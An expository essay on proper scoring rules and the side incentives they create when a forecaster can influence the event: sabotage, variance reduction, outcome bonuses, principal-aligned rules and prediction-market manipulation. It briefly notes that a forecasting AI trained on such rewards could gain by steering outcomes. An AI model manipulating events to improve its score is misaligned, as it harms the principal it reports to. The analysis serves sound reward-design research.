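# Proper scoring rules as rewards when the forecaster can influence the outcome

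## Proper scoring rules and the assumption that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability forecast based on what then happened. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare forecasting methods, economists use them to pay people for stating their beliefs, and machine-learning researchers use them to train models. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster maximizes their expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Proper rules are therefore an obvious choice for anyone who has to reward a forecaster without knowing what the forecaster believes.

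However, the guarantee assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. An employee who forecasts whether their own project will finish on time can influence it, and so can a newspaper whose readers act on its predictions. In such cases, the scoring rule also rewards some ways of using that influence, and whoever designs the reward needs to know which ones.

### Scores and propriety

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. The forecaster reports a probability p. The outcome y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and the principal (the party that asks for the forecast and sets the reward) pays S(p, y). If the true probability of rain is q, a forecaster who knows this and reports p expects to earn

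S(p, q) = q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q. Honest reporting therefore maximizes the expected score under any proper rule, and it is the only report that does so if the rule is strictly proper. In practice, q stands for the forecaster's own belief, since nobody can report a probability they do not know. The theory also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score, not about risk.

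Many plausible formulas fail this test. Suppose the principal pays the probability the forecaster placed on what happened, which is p if it rains and 1 − p if it does not. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from an honest report and 0.7 from a report of 100%. Exaggerating increases the expected payment for every belief other than exactly 50%.

The Brier score repairs this by squaring the error. It pays −(p − y)², so that a perfect forecast earns 0 and the worst possible one earns −1. Its expected value is

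−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²
= −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The report appears only in the term −(p − q)², which reaches its maximum of zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Under this score, the forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects −0.21 for reporting 70% and −0.30 for reporting 100%. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier, in 1950, as the first to look for a score that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly.

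The other widely used rule is the logarithmic score, which goes back at least to a 1952 paper by Good. The score is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. It is also strictly proper, but it has no lower bound. Frongillo and Kash (2012) point out in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that a forecaster who gives an event probability 0 and then sees it happen receives a score of minus infinity. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the logarithmic score with its sign reversed is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

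Scoring conventions differ between papers. Many authors treat scores as penalties, so lower is better, but here they are rewards. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, both "rain" and "no rain" for example, so for a yes-or-no question it gives exactly twice the figure used here.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex function

The Brier and logarithmic scores belong to a very large family, and one theorem describes all of it. McCarthy and Savage found the result for questions with finitely many answers, and Gneiting and Raftery later proved a general version. Write G(q) for the honest expected score, S(q, q): what a forecaster expects to earn by telling the truth when the truth is q. Leaving aside some technical conditions about infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when G is convex and

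S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p),

where G′(p) is the slope of G at p. The right-hand side is the equation of the tangent to G at the point p, read off at q. Setting q to 1 gives what the principal has to pay if the event happens, which is G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p). Setting q to 0 gives the payment if it does not happen, which is G(p) − pG′(p).

For the Brier score, G(q) = −q(1 − q), and substituting this into the two formulas gives −(1 − p)² and −p², as it should.

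The theorem can be pictured on a graph with the true probability q on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the expected score on the vertical axis. For a fixed report, such as p = 0.7, the expected score is a straight line, because it is an average of two fixed scores weighted by q and 1 − q. Under the Brier score, the line for 0.7 rises from −0.49 at the left edge, where the event never happens, to −0.09 at the right edge, where it always does. Each possible report has its own line. Propriety requires that at each q, no line is higher than the line for the report q. The curve G is therefore the upper edge of all the lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. This is essentially the argument Frongillo and Kash give for why convexity appears.

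The Brier curve is convex, falling from 0 at both ends to −0.25 in the middle. The line for a report of 0.7 touches the curve at q = 0.7, at a height of −0.21, and lies below it everywhere else. If the true probability is 0.5, the line is at −0.29 and the curve is at −0.25, so reporting 0.7 instead of 0.5 lowers the expected score by 0.04.

The construction also works in reverse, so a principal can get a proper rule by drawing any bounded convex curve and taking its tangents. Where the curve has a kink, any line that touches it there and never goes above it will do. If the curve has a straight stretch, all the reports along that stretch share one line and earn the same, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. For example, a rule that pays 1 if the side the forecaster called more likely wins, and 0 otherwise, has a V-shaped curve. A forecaster who believes 80% expects the same reward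 from reporting 60%, 80% or 95%.

The curvature of G determines where on the scale the rule penalizes errors most. The Brier curve has the same curvature everywhere, so an error of a given size lowers the expected score by the same amount at any point. Reporting 5% when the truth is 1% loses 0.0016, as does reporting 54% when the truth is 50%. The logarithmic curve bends more sharply towards the two ends. With natural logarithms, the error at 1% loses about 0.025 and the error at 50% about 0.003, nearly eight times less. This gives a principal who cares about rare disasters some reason to prefer the logarithmic score, though the same increase in curvature makes its worst payments unbounded.

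All of this also holds for questions with more than two possible answers. The report is then a list of probabilities, G is a convex surface over all such lists, and tangent planes replace tangent lines. For a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, the continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for whether the temperature exceeds each possible threshold.

### Divergence and entropy

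With the sign reversed, the algebra for the Brier score says that the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The *divergence*, (p − q)², measures how far the report p is from the true probability q. The *entropy*, q(1 − q), measures how hard the event is to predict, even for someone who knows its probability exactly. A forecaster who always reports the true probability still loses an average of 0.25 per toss of a fair coin, but only 0.09 per event with a 90% chance.

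The expected loss under every proper rule splits in this way. Waghmare and Ziegel define the entropy as the expected loss of an honest report and the divergence as the additional expected loss of the report actually made. Entropy is therefore −G(q), the depth of the curve below zero, and divergence is the vertical gap between the curve and the line for that report. (Gneiting and Raftery call G itself the "generalized entropy", which has the opposite sign.) For the logarithmic score, the two parts are Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

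| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the event happens | −(1 − p)² | log p |
| Reward if it does not | −p² | log(1 − p) |
| Honest expected score G(q) | −q(1 − q) | q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) |
| Entropy | q(1 − q) | −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) |
| Divergence | (p − q)² | q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) |

While q is fixed, the forecaster controls only the divergence. Entropy depends on the question the principal asked, and no report changes it, so it cannot distort an individual report. It can still mislead a principal who compares forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores earned on different sets of questions mix skill with the predictability of the events, since weather, for example, is easier to forecast in some places and seasons than in others.

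A forecaster who can move q controls both parts. In the picture, the forecaster can choose the point on the axis as well as the line above it. Under the Brier score, turning an even chance into a 90% chance raises the expected score of an honest forecast from −0.25 to −0.09 without any improvement in forecasting.

### The assumption McCarthy wrote down

Much of the theory of proper scoring rules began with weather forecasting, where the forecast does not affect the outcome. John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in a 1956 paper, "Measures of the Value of Information". In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his real subjective probabilities. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote the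 1956 paper's explicit assumption (iv) that neither the forecaster nor the principal "can influence the predicted event". They add that most later work assumes the forecast does not affect the event.

The inequality S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome, because it uses the same event probability q for both reports. If reporting p instead of q would shift the event's probability to some other value r, the forecaster has to compare S(q, q) with S(p, r), and propriety does not determine which is larger.

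The standard definition of equivalent scoring rules also depends on the assumption. Waghmare and Ziegel count two rules as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus an amount that depends only on the outcome, because neither change affects which report is best. This is correct if the forecaster can only report. But adding a bonus of £1,000 whenever the event happens, which leaves the best report unchanged, gives anyone able to bring the event about a reason to do so. Equivalent rules can thus be very different rewards for a forecaster with influence.

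McCarthy considered people who control outcomes, but in the context of contracts rather than forecasts. In the 1981 letter, McCarthy conjectured that if the success of a business depends wholly on one contractor, the owner can fully motivate that contractor only by selling them the business.

### Three routes of influence

Forecasters come to influence events in three main ways.

The most direct way for a forecaster to influence the outcome is to act on the event. For example, a company might run an internal prediction market in which staff bet on whether a new product will launch successfully, including some of the staff who are building it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* that such a market may reward sabotage. The influence comes from what the forecaster does outside the forecast, which the principal may be unable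 to see, and the forecast itself need not affect anyone.

A forecaster can also influence an event just by publishing a forecast that people react to. When a traffic service predicts a jam on the motorway, some drivers take another road, and the jam may not form. A prediction that a bank is about to fail can instead make the failure more likely, because depositors may rush to withdraw their money. Oesterheld and colleagues use a newspaper's forecast of a bank run as an example. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. The probability of the event becomes a function of the probability reported, even though the forecaster does nothing except report.

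The last way a forecaster can influence the outcome is through the principal's own decision. Suppose a shopkeeper is choosing between two sites for a second shop and asks an expert how likely each would be to make a profit within a year. The shopkeeper reads the two forecasts and opens on one of the sites. The expert has done nothing to either shop and the public has not seen the forecasts, but the report has helped determine which forecast can be checked. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* describes the resulting conflict of interest, in which an expert seeking predictive accuracy has an incentive to steer the principal towards the more predictable action. The principal also cannot score the forecast for the rejected site, because no shop opens there.

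## Calculating what a scoring rule pays for besides accuracy

A forecaster who can change the probability of an event still does best to report it honestly, as long as the report itself has no effect on the event. If the forecaster brings the probability to r, the best report is r, and it earns G(r) on average. Leaving the event alone at q and reporting q would have earned G(q). The rule therefore pays

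G(r) − G(q)

for the change. This difference is the *side incentive*. A principal can work it out before offering the reward, by writing down G and evaluating it at the probabilities the forecaster could plausibly bring about. A forecaster who cares only about the reward will make the change whenever the difference exceeds what the change would cost them. (Where the report itself moves the probability, the forecaster may have to misreport in order to reach r, and the difference is then an upper limit on the gain.)

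### Comparing G before and after the change

Raising the event's probability from 50% to 90%, as in the earlier example, increases G by 0.16 under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, with natural logarithms, G rises from −0.693 to −0.325, an increase of about 0.37. The table also includes the spherical score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²).

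| Rule | G(q) | Gain from 0.5 to 0.9 | Gain from 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −q(1 − q) | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic | q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Spherical | √(q² + (1 − q)²) | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, because a principal can multiply any of these rules by a positive constant without affecting honesty. Under the logarithmic score, moving an outcome's probability from 90% to 100% raises the expected score nearly as much as moving it from 50% to 90%. Under the Brier score, the last 10 points add little more than half as much as the previous 40. A forecaster who can make a nearly certain outcome certain is therefore a greater worry under the logarithmic score.

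Rescaling a scoring rule does not change the balance between its rewards for accuracy and for influence. Under the Brier score, a report that is ten points off lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.01, while moving the event's probability from 50% to 90% and reporting it accurately raises the expected score by 0.16. The ratio is one to sixteen whether the principal pays in pennies or in thousands of pounds. Lowering the stakes deters interference only if interfering has a drawback for the forecaster that does not shrink with the reward, such as effort or the risk of dismissal.

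*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five strictly proper rules as rewards for training OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b to forecast: the three in the table and two from another family, the beta scores. Honest forecasts get the best expected score under all five, yet the trained models differed in overall performance, in calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies) and in how they used the probability scale. The rules' side incentives also differ, which would matter for a model that could influence the events it forecasts.

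### The slope of G is the forecaster's stake

The slope of G shows which way a forecaster would like the event to go. Subtracting the payment if the event does not happen, G(p) − pG′(p), from the payment if it does, G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p), leaves

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) = G′(p).

Reporting p is therefore like holding a bet on the event with a stake of G′(p), the score if the event happens minus the score if it does not. For the Brier score, the stake is 2p − 1. A report of 90% scores −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it does not, so the stake is 0.80. A report of 30% has a stake of −0.40, so this forecaster would prefer the event not to happen. For the logarithmic score, the stake is log(p/(1 − p)), or about 2.2 at 90%.

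After a forecaster reports p, moving the probability from q to r raises their expected score by G′(p)(r − q), because the expected score for a fixed report is linear in the probability. Under the Brier score, someone who honestly reports 70% and then finds a way to raise the probability to 90% gains 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Had they planned this from the start, they would have reported 90% and gained 0.12. Someone who reported 50% gains nothing from interfering afterwards. A principal can therefore weaken the side incentive by collecting the report before the forecaster knows of any opportunity to interfere, although a forecaster whose report gives them a stake in the outcome will still want to use an opportunity that turns up later.

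The slope also gives a good estimate of the reward for a small change. Under the Brier score, raising an event's probability from 50% to 51% adds 0.0001 to the expected score, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds 0.0081, or 81 times as much. Slight influence is therefore a bigger problem on questions whose answer is already fairly clear.

### Why no strictly proper rule is neutral

Every strictly proper rule creates some side incentive. A rule without one would need G to have the same value at every probability the forecaster can bring about, which is impossible because G is strictly convex.

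If a forecaster can move an event's probability from m to either a or b, with m between them, then under a strictly proper rule at least one of the moves raises the expected score of an honest report. The expected score for reporting m is a straight line with height G(m) at m, so the line is at least that high at a or at b. The curve G lies strictly above this line everywhere except at m, so an honest report at that end has an expected score greater than G(m). Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of outcomes to compare the scores of different accurate forecasts.

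The forecaster can still be indifferent to particular changes in the probability. Under the Brier score, G is −0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the forecaster gains nothing by moving the probability from one to the other. The proof shows only that the forecaster cannot be indifferent among all the probabilities in a range.

If G is a straight line, the payment does not depend on the report, and if the line is also flat, the payment is a fixed sum. Boeken and colleagues exclude such constant rules because they are only trivially proper.

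*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) considers using a constant scoring rule and relying on the threat of an audit to keep the forecaster honest. The principal pays a fixed salary, and the audit, which costs the forecaster c, is least likely when the report matches the true probability. Honesty is then optimal because it minimizes the expected cost of the audit. The paper concedes that it is unclear how to impose such a cost on an algorithm. The scheme is also difficult to use with human forecasters, because an auditor who can tell how far a report is from the true probability must already have much of the information that the principal wanted from the forecaster.

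The curvature of G also rewards research. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance, but could study it and learn whether the chance is really 90% or 10%, which are equally likely. Under the Brier score, an honest report has an expected score of −0.25 without the study and −0.09 with it, whichever chance the study finds. The study therefore adds 0.16, exactly as much as forcing the event's chance up to 90% would. If G were a straight line, the study would add nothing on average, so a principal who flattens G to discourage interference also discourages research.

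A principal could flatten G over part of the range, for example by paying nothing for reports below 20%, and for higher reports paying 0.8 if the event happens and −0.2 if it does not. G is then zero up to 20% and q − 0.2 above it. This rule is proper and gives the forecaster no reason to turn a 15% risk into a 5% risk, but it also gives them no reason to say which of the two the risk is.

### Paying for certainty and paying for outcomes

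The same mathematics describes contracts. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2022) studies an agent who can buy information, then picks a contract from a menu and takes an action that the principal cannot see. Each contract's payment depends only on the outcome. The paper shows that every such menu is equivalent to a proper scoring rule, because choosing a contract reveals the agent's beliefs just as a forecast would. G(q) is then the agent's expected pay under the best contract on the menu, and the agent takes the action that maximizes G minus the action's cost. A side incentive is therefore a kind of performance pay, and the important question is whether it pays for something the principal wants.

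Their example is a television company whose producer chooses between two scripts. If viewers prefer shows with a female lead, script A has an 80% chance of becoming a hit and script B has 50%. If viewers do not, the chances are 40% and 30%. Suppose the company asks the producer for the probability of a hit and pays the Brier score. If viewers prefer a female lead, script A earns the producer 0.09 more than script B. If they do not, script B earns 0.03 more because its failure is easier to predict, even though it is less likely to succeed.

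This happens because the Brier score is symmetric: swapping the labels "yes" and "no" leaves the scores unchanged, so G(q) equals G(1 − q). The curve is lowest at 50%, and moving q further from 50% in either direction raises the expected score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that an honest expert's expected score is higher when the expert is more certain about the outcome. A forecaster under such a rule therefore has an incentive for *variance reduction*, making the event more predictable in either direction. Ensuring failure earns the same expected score as ensuring success, and is often much easier.

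Other rules create an incentive for *outcome shaping* because they reward one answer more than the other. Only symmetric strictly proper rules always give higher expected scores for more extreme distributions, although Hudson writes that all strictly proper rules do. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* includes among its rewards the Beta(2,8) score, whose curvature is proportional to q(1 − q)⁷ and so is concentrated at low probabilities. In the standard form, which gives a score of zero to a perfect forecast of either outcome, the expected score G is lowest near 30%. Reducing the chance of an event from 45% to 35% therefore lowers the expected score, even though it makes the event more predictable.

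Hudson prefers symmetric rules because they do not require the principal to specify how much each outcome is worth, which is hard to do when the forecaster is a powerful AI system. However, a symmetric rule rewards the forecaster equally for making a good outcome certain and for making a bad one certain.

### Adding a bonus for one outcome

A principal who does know which outcome is better can add a bonus c that the forecaster receives whenever that outcome occurs. The best report stays the same, as with the earlier £1,000 bonus, but the bonus adds c times q to G. This tilts the curve upwards on the right without changing how much it bends.

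With the Brier score and a bonus of 1, the forecaster receives 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it does not, so that

G(q) = −q(1 − q) + q = q².

This curve rises from 0 to 1, so the rule rewards changing the event's probability only when the change makes the event more likely. Moving it from 50% to 90% now earns 0.56, and moving it from 50% to 10% loses 0.24. Previously, both changes earned 0.16. The television producer now earns more from script A with either kind of viewer, by 0.39 or by 0.07. The curvature has not changed, so the study that reveals whether the chance is 90% or 10% is still worth 0.16.

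With a smaller bonus c, the lowest point of the curve is at (1 − c)/2, and below that point the forecaster still gains by making the event less likely. For a bonus of 0.5, the lowest point is at 25%. A bonus of 1 is therefore the smallest that removes every reward for causing failure. It also more than triples the reward for raising the event's probability from 50% to 90%. This is good if the forecaster can only do so by working harder, but dangerous if they could also do it by cutting corners.

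No finite bonus has the same effect on the logarithmic score. The slope of its G becomes log(q/(1 − q)) + c, and the logarithm falls without limit as q approaches zero. With a bonus of 5, the forecaster still gains from making the event rarer if its probability is below about 0.7%. That gain is at most 0.007, while making such an event certain earns about 5. If the principal accepts only reports between 1% and 99%, the slope without the bonus never falls below −4.6, so a bonus of 4.6 is enough. But the forecaster's reports can then no longer distinguish a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

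The principal must add the bonus to the score, not multiply the score by it. If a Brier penalty counts w times as much when the event happens, a forecaster who believes the event has probability q does best to report wq/(wq + 1 − q). With w = 2 and q = 50%, that is 67%. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that impatience can have this effect without anyone intending it. A forecaster who discounts later payments gives less weight to the score for whichever outcome pays out later, which makes the Brier score improper.

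### Forecasting a number

Many forecasts are a single number, such as how many days a task will take. The principal can then set the reward to −(x − m)², where m is the forecast and x is the actual figure. The forecaster does best by reporting the mean of x. The expected reward is then minus the variance of x, because the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The side incentive therefore equals the reduction in variance, whether the mean rises or falls. The Brier score is a special case, since q(1 − q) is the variance of a quantity that equals 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.

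Suppose a manager's team, working at full speed, is equally likely to finish in 6, 8, 10, 12 or 14 days. The mean is 10 and the variance is 8, so an honest forecast has an expected score of −8. If the manager forecasts 10 days and holds any work finished early until day 10, the expected score rises to −4. Forecasting 14 days and always finishing on day 14 gives a perfect score of 0 but wastes four days on average. Asking for a full probability distribution does not solve this. Under the continuous ranked probability score, an honest forecast at full speed has an expected score of −1.6, while forecasting day 14 with certainty and always finishing then still scores 0.

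Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, analyse this problem for software teams, where a worker can slow down but cannot go faster than their best effort. They warn that a manager and a worker could collude, with the manager forecasting a late date and the worker slowing down to match it. Their solution starts from a theorem of Savage's about rules for eliciting a mean. If the rule is differentiable in the forecast, reporting the mean is optimal exactly when the score has the form

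f(x) + G(m) + (x − m)G′(m),

where G is convex and f can be almost any function of the outcome alone. Squared error has G(m) = m² and f(x) = −x², and the penalty for variance comes entirely from f. The principal is free to replace f with something that makes finishing late costly.

For the team above, if no task can take longer than 14 days, the principal can choose f(x) = 196 − 28x. The score becomes 196 − 28x + 2xm − m², and an honest forecast scores (14 − m)² on average, whatever the variance. Working at full speed now gives an average score of 16, and always taking 14 days gives 0. With a forecast of 10 days, each day of delay lowers the manager's score by 8. Bacon and colleagues assume that workers already have some reason to work at full speed, or at least none to slow down, so the score only has to avoid rewarding delay.

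This rule can leave out the variance only because the forecaster doesn't report it. If the principal also wants an honest report of how uncertain the finishing date is, G has to be strictly convex over whole distributions, which again gives the forecaster an incentive to alter the spread.

### Scoring against a baseline

Raw scores depend on how hard the questions are, so a principal may prefer to pay for improvement over a standard forecast b, such as the historical frequency of the event. The payment is then S(p, y) − S(b, y). The forecaster cannot affect b, so honesty remains optimal, and an honest forecaster expects to earn

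G(q) − S(b, q).

This is the divergence of the baseline b from the true probability. The forecaster's reward is zero if the baseline is exactly right and increases as the baseline gets further from the truth.

Suppose that nine in ten of a company's projects finish on time. The company pays each project leader the Brier score of their forecast minus the score that a forecast of 90% would have earned. A leader who honestly forecasts a probability q of finishing on time expects to earn (q − 0.9)². A leader who makes sure the project is late, and forecasts this, earns 0.81, while one who makes sure it is on time, and forecasts that, earns 0.01. Under the ordinary Brier score, either would gain 0.09 compared with leaving the probability at 90%. Subtracting the baseline can also reverse the incentive. Raising a project's chance of finishing on time from 60% to 90% increases the expected ordinary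 score by 0.15 but reduces the expected score against the baseline by 0.09.

Subtracting a fixed baseline S(b, y) adds an outcome bonus, since S(b, y) depends only on what happens. Under the Brier score, a baseline of b has the same effect on the side incentive as a bonus of 1 − 2b for the event. A baseline of zero gives the bonus of 1 that turned G into q², and a baseline of 90% gives a bonus of −0.8, which is a penalty for finishing on time. The principal should therefore choose a baseline as carefully as an explicit bonus. In a market that pays traders for improving on the previous price, the baseline is the last trader's forecast.

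Meteorologists often also divide the improvement over the baseline by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have achieved. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these *skill scores* are generally improper, even if the underlying rule is proper. For a single event with a baseline of 90%, the division multiplies the Brier penalty by 100 if the event happens and by only about 1.2 if it does not. A forecaster who thinks the event has a 50% chance then does best to report almost 99%. Gneiting and Raftery cite Murphy's 1973 result that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible when the skill score covers a large number of independent forecasts. The reward for outcomes that were unlikely under the baseline does not average out in this way, because the forecaster can earn it again on each event they influence.

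The reward for surprise exists because the baseline stays fixed when the forecaster changes the event. Hudson instead subtracts the score of a rival forecaster who knows the same true probabilities. When q changes, the rival's expected score from reporting honestly changes by the same amount as the forecaster's, so the gain cancels.

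## Forecasters who can act on the event they forecast

An employee who is rewarded for forecast accuracy and predicts that a product will probably miss its launch date earns more if it does. Under the Brier score, an employee who reports a 30% chance of an on-time launch scores 0.4 lower if the launch is on time than if it is late. Each percentage point they then take off the chance of an on-time launch raises their expected score by the same amount, so they have no reason to stop before the launch is certain to be late, unless further delay becomes harder or riskier to cause.

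### When interference is worth its cost

Suppose the company pays a fixed fee plus £1,000 times the Brier score. The employee honestly reports 30%, then notices that leaving a fault unrepaired would cut the chance of an on-time launch to 5%. Neglecting the repair raises their expected pay by 0.4 × 0.25 × £1,000, or £100. An employee who planned the neglect from the start would report 5% and expect to gain £162.50.

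If the company has a 2% chance of discovering the neglect, and dismissal would cost the employee £10,000, the expected cost is £200 and neither kind of neglect is worthwhile. If the company multiplies the score by £1,500 instead, the employee would gain about £244 from the planned neglect, which makes it worthwhile, but only £150 from the unplanned neglect.

Often a forecaster can choose how far to push, and each further point costs more than the last. Let b be the number by which the principal multiplies the Brier score, and suppose that moving the probability by d costs the forecaster 2d². A forecaster who plans to move it from q to q + d, and to report the new figure, gains

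b[(2q − 1)d + d²] − 2d².

With q at 60%, the forecaster does best by raising the probability to 70% if b = 1, to 90% if b = 1.5, and to 100% if b = 2. The shift grows much faster than the reward because a forecaster who makes the event more likely can also report a higher probability, which increases their stake in the event happening. A forecaster who has already reported 60% can't raise their report, and would move the probability by only 5, 7.5 or 10 points. Where the cost of interfering rises in this way, a modest cut in the reward can prevent most of the interference.

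### Rules that never pay for harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo looked for scoring rules that are safe whatever the forecaster can do. The principal assigns a utility to each outcome. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes a proper rule as *principal-aligned* if it gives the forecaster no incentive to take any action that lowers the principal's expected utility.

With two outcomes, the condition is easy to derive. Let y = 1 be the outcome the principal prefers. After a report of r, an action that lowers its probability by d changes the forecaster's expected score by

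−d[S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)].

A forecaster who has reported r never gains by causing the worse outcome if the score for the better outcome, S(r, 1), is at least as large as the score for the worse one, S(r, 0). This must hold for every r, because the forecaster might honestly report any probability. The difference between the two scores is the slope of G at r, so G never falls as the better outcome becomes more likely. A forecaster who plans the harm before reporting therefore gains nothing either.

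The slope of a convex curve is lowest at its left end, so a principal needs to check only the report of 0%. The Brier score with a bonus of 1 just passes this test, which makes it principal-aligned, and it is still strictly proper. No finite bonus is enough for the logarithmic score to pass.

With three or more outcomes, an aligned rule can't reward all the information in a forecast. Suppose a launch is worth 10 to the company if it is early, 8 if it is on time and 0 if it is late. A certain on-time launch has the same expected value, 8, as a gamble with an 80% chance of being early and a 20% chance of being late. An aligned rule has to give an honest forecaster the same expected score in both cases. If the gamble scored higher, for example, a forecaster could gain by replacing the certain on-time launch with a slightly worse gamble. The honest forecaster's expected score, G, can therefore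 depend only on the principal's expected utility, and must never fall as that utility rises. Such a rule rewards the forecaster for estimating how much the launch will be worth to the company, but not for distinguishing a safe launch from a risky one with the same expected value.

This result assumes that the forecaster can turn any set of probabilities into any other. Few employees can do this, and Shi and colleagues found a richer set of aligned rules when they restricted what the forecaster could do. For example, if a team can only delay a launch, the rule only has to pay at least as much for an earlier launch as for a later one, whatever the report. Brier's original formula, which sums the squared errors over all outcomes, meets this condition with an added bonus of 2 for an on-time launch and 4 for an early one. It remains strictly proper, so the company can still learn all three probabilities.

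### Why aligning a whole market is so expensive

A company that wants forecasts from several employees can pay for them cheaply with a market scoring rule. The employees take turns replacing the current price, a probability, with their own. Each earns the score of the new price minus the score of the price it replaced. The scores of the intermediate prices cancel in the sum, so the company pays the score of the last price minus the score of the first. With the Brier score and a starting price of 50%, it never pays more than 0.25 in total, however many people trade.

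However, a trader who moves the price from s to r has a stake of 2(r − s) in the event. Someone who lowers the price of an on-time launch from 90% to 80% has a stake of −0.2, so they would gain from a delay even though they expect the launch to be on time.

The company has to pay the bonus to each trader separately, because a bonus built into the scoring rule appears in both the new score and the old one and cancels out. In the worst case, a trader moves the price from 100% to 0% and has a stake of −2, so each trader needs a bonus of 2 if the launch is on time. If 100 traders each trade once and each unit of score is worth £100, the ordinary market costs the company at most £25, while the aligned market can cost £20,025.

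Shi and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable. With n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as a mechanism without that requirement. Ordinary markets are cheap because the losing traders pay most of what the winners receive. In an aligned market, no trader can be allowed to earn more from a late launch than from a punctual one. No trader will therefore take the other side of a bet on punctuality, so the company has to take it against everyone. An entry fee could recover some of the money, but people who expect a late launch would not pay for a bonus they don't expect to receive, and the company wants their information too.

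Limiting how far each trader can move the price reduces the bonus needed. If the limit is 5 points, the most negative stake is −0.1, and a bonus of £10 each is enough, for a total of £1,000 across the 100 traders. The cost still rises with the number of traders, and it takes at least ten traders to move the price from 50% to certainty. *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by Huang and Shoham, proposed such limits for a different problem, a trader who wants to push up the price and doesn't care about losing money. A company that lets people trade repeatedly would have to apply the limit to each person's total position, not to each trade.

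### What happens when traders pull in opposite directions

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models employees who trade on whether a project will meet its deadline. They start with different opinions, dislike risk, and can each spend money or effort to move the odds of success in either direction. In the model, employees work toward the outcome they bet on, and their opposing efforts usually do not cancel out.

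In the model, a trader's effort increases with the gap between their own estimate of the chance of success and the market price. If two equally cautious traders end up with estimates of 30% and 10%, the price settles at about 18%, which is 12 points below the optimist's estimate and 8 points above the pessimist's. The optimist therefore makes the greater effort, and the project becomes a little more likely to succeed. When the project is likely to succeed, the pessimist makes the greater effort. The net push is always towards 50%, though it never carries the price past that point. A lone forecaster under the Brier score, by contrast, gains by moving the event's probability away from 50%.

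The direction of the push depends on how the model represents effort. In this model, a given effort multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so an effort that raises a 50% chance to 52.5% would raise a 90% chance only to about 90.9%. Ottaviani and Sørensen also assume that traders take the price as given, which they concede may be unrealistic. Wasted effort is a more general problem than the direction of the push, because two people who work against each other both put in effort and partly undo each other's work.

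*Trading on a Rigged Game* models a market in which some of the people who decide the outcome might not trade. It finds that when some of them are unlikely to join, equilibrium prices reveal the outcome that traders should expect given their private information.

Ottaviani and Sørensen left it to others to measure how much manipulation occurs. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, and lists traders with ulterior motives among the reasons to doubt such markets. The accuracy of a company's market is little evidence of how much manipulation occurs. If a market correctly gives a project a 90% chance of meeting its deadline, the staff may have known the schedule well, or they may have worked harder because they had bet on it. To distinguish these explanations, a company would have to compare similar projects with and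 without a market.

People can also manipulate the price to influence a decision, without changing the event itself. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports a laboratory experiment on this, in which managers made too little use of market prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone was enough to make them choose worse policies. A company's prediction market might also lose its value if managers suspect staff of controlling the events they bet on.

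### Trading on one's own conduct

Public prediction markets now provide real cases of forecasters who can influence the outcome. On Kalshi and Polymarket, two large exchanges, people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens, and some of those events are decisions made by a single person.

Bets can change the event they are meant to predict. In October 2025, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase recited a list of words on an earnings call because traders had bet on whether those words would come up.

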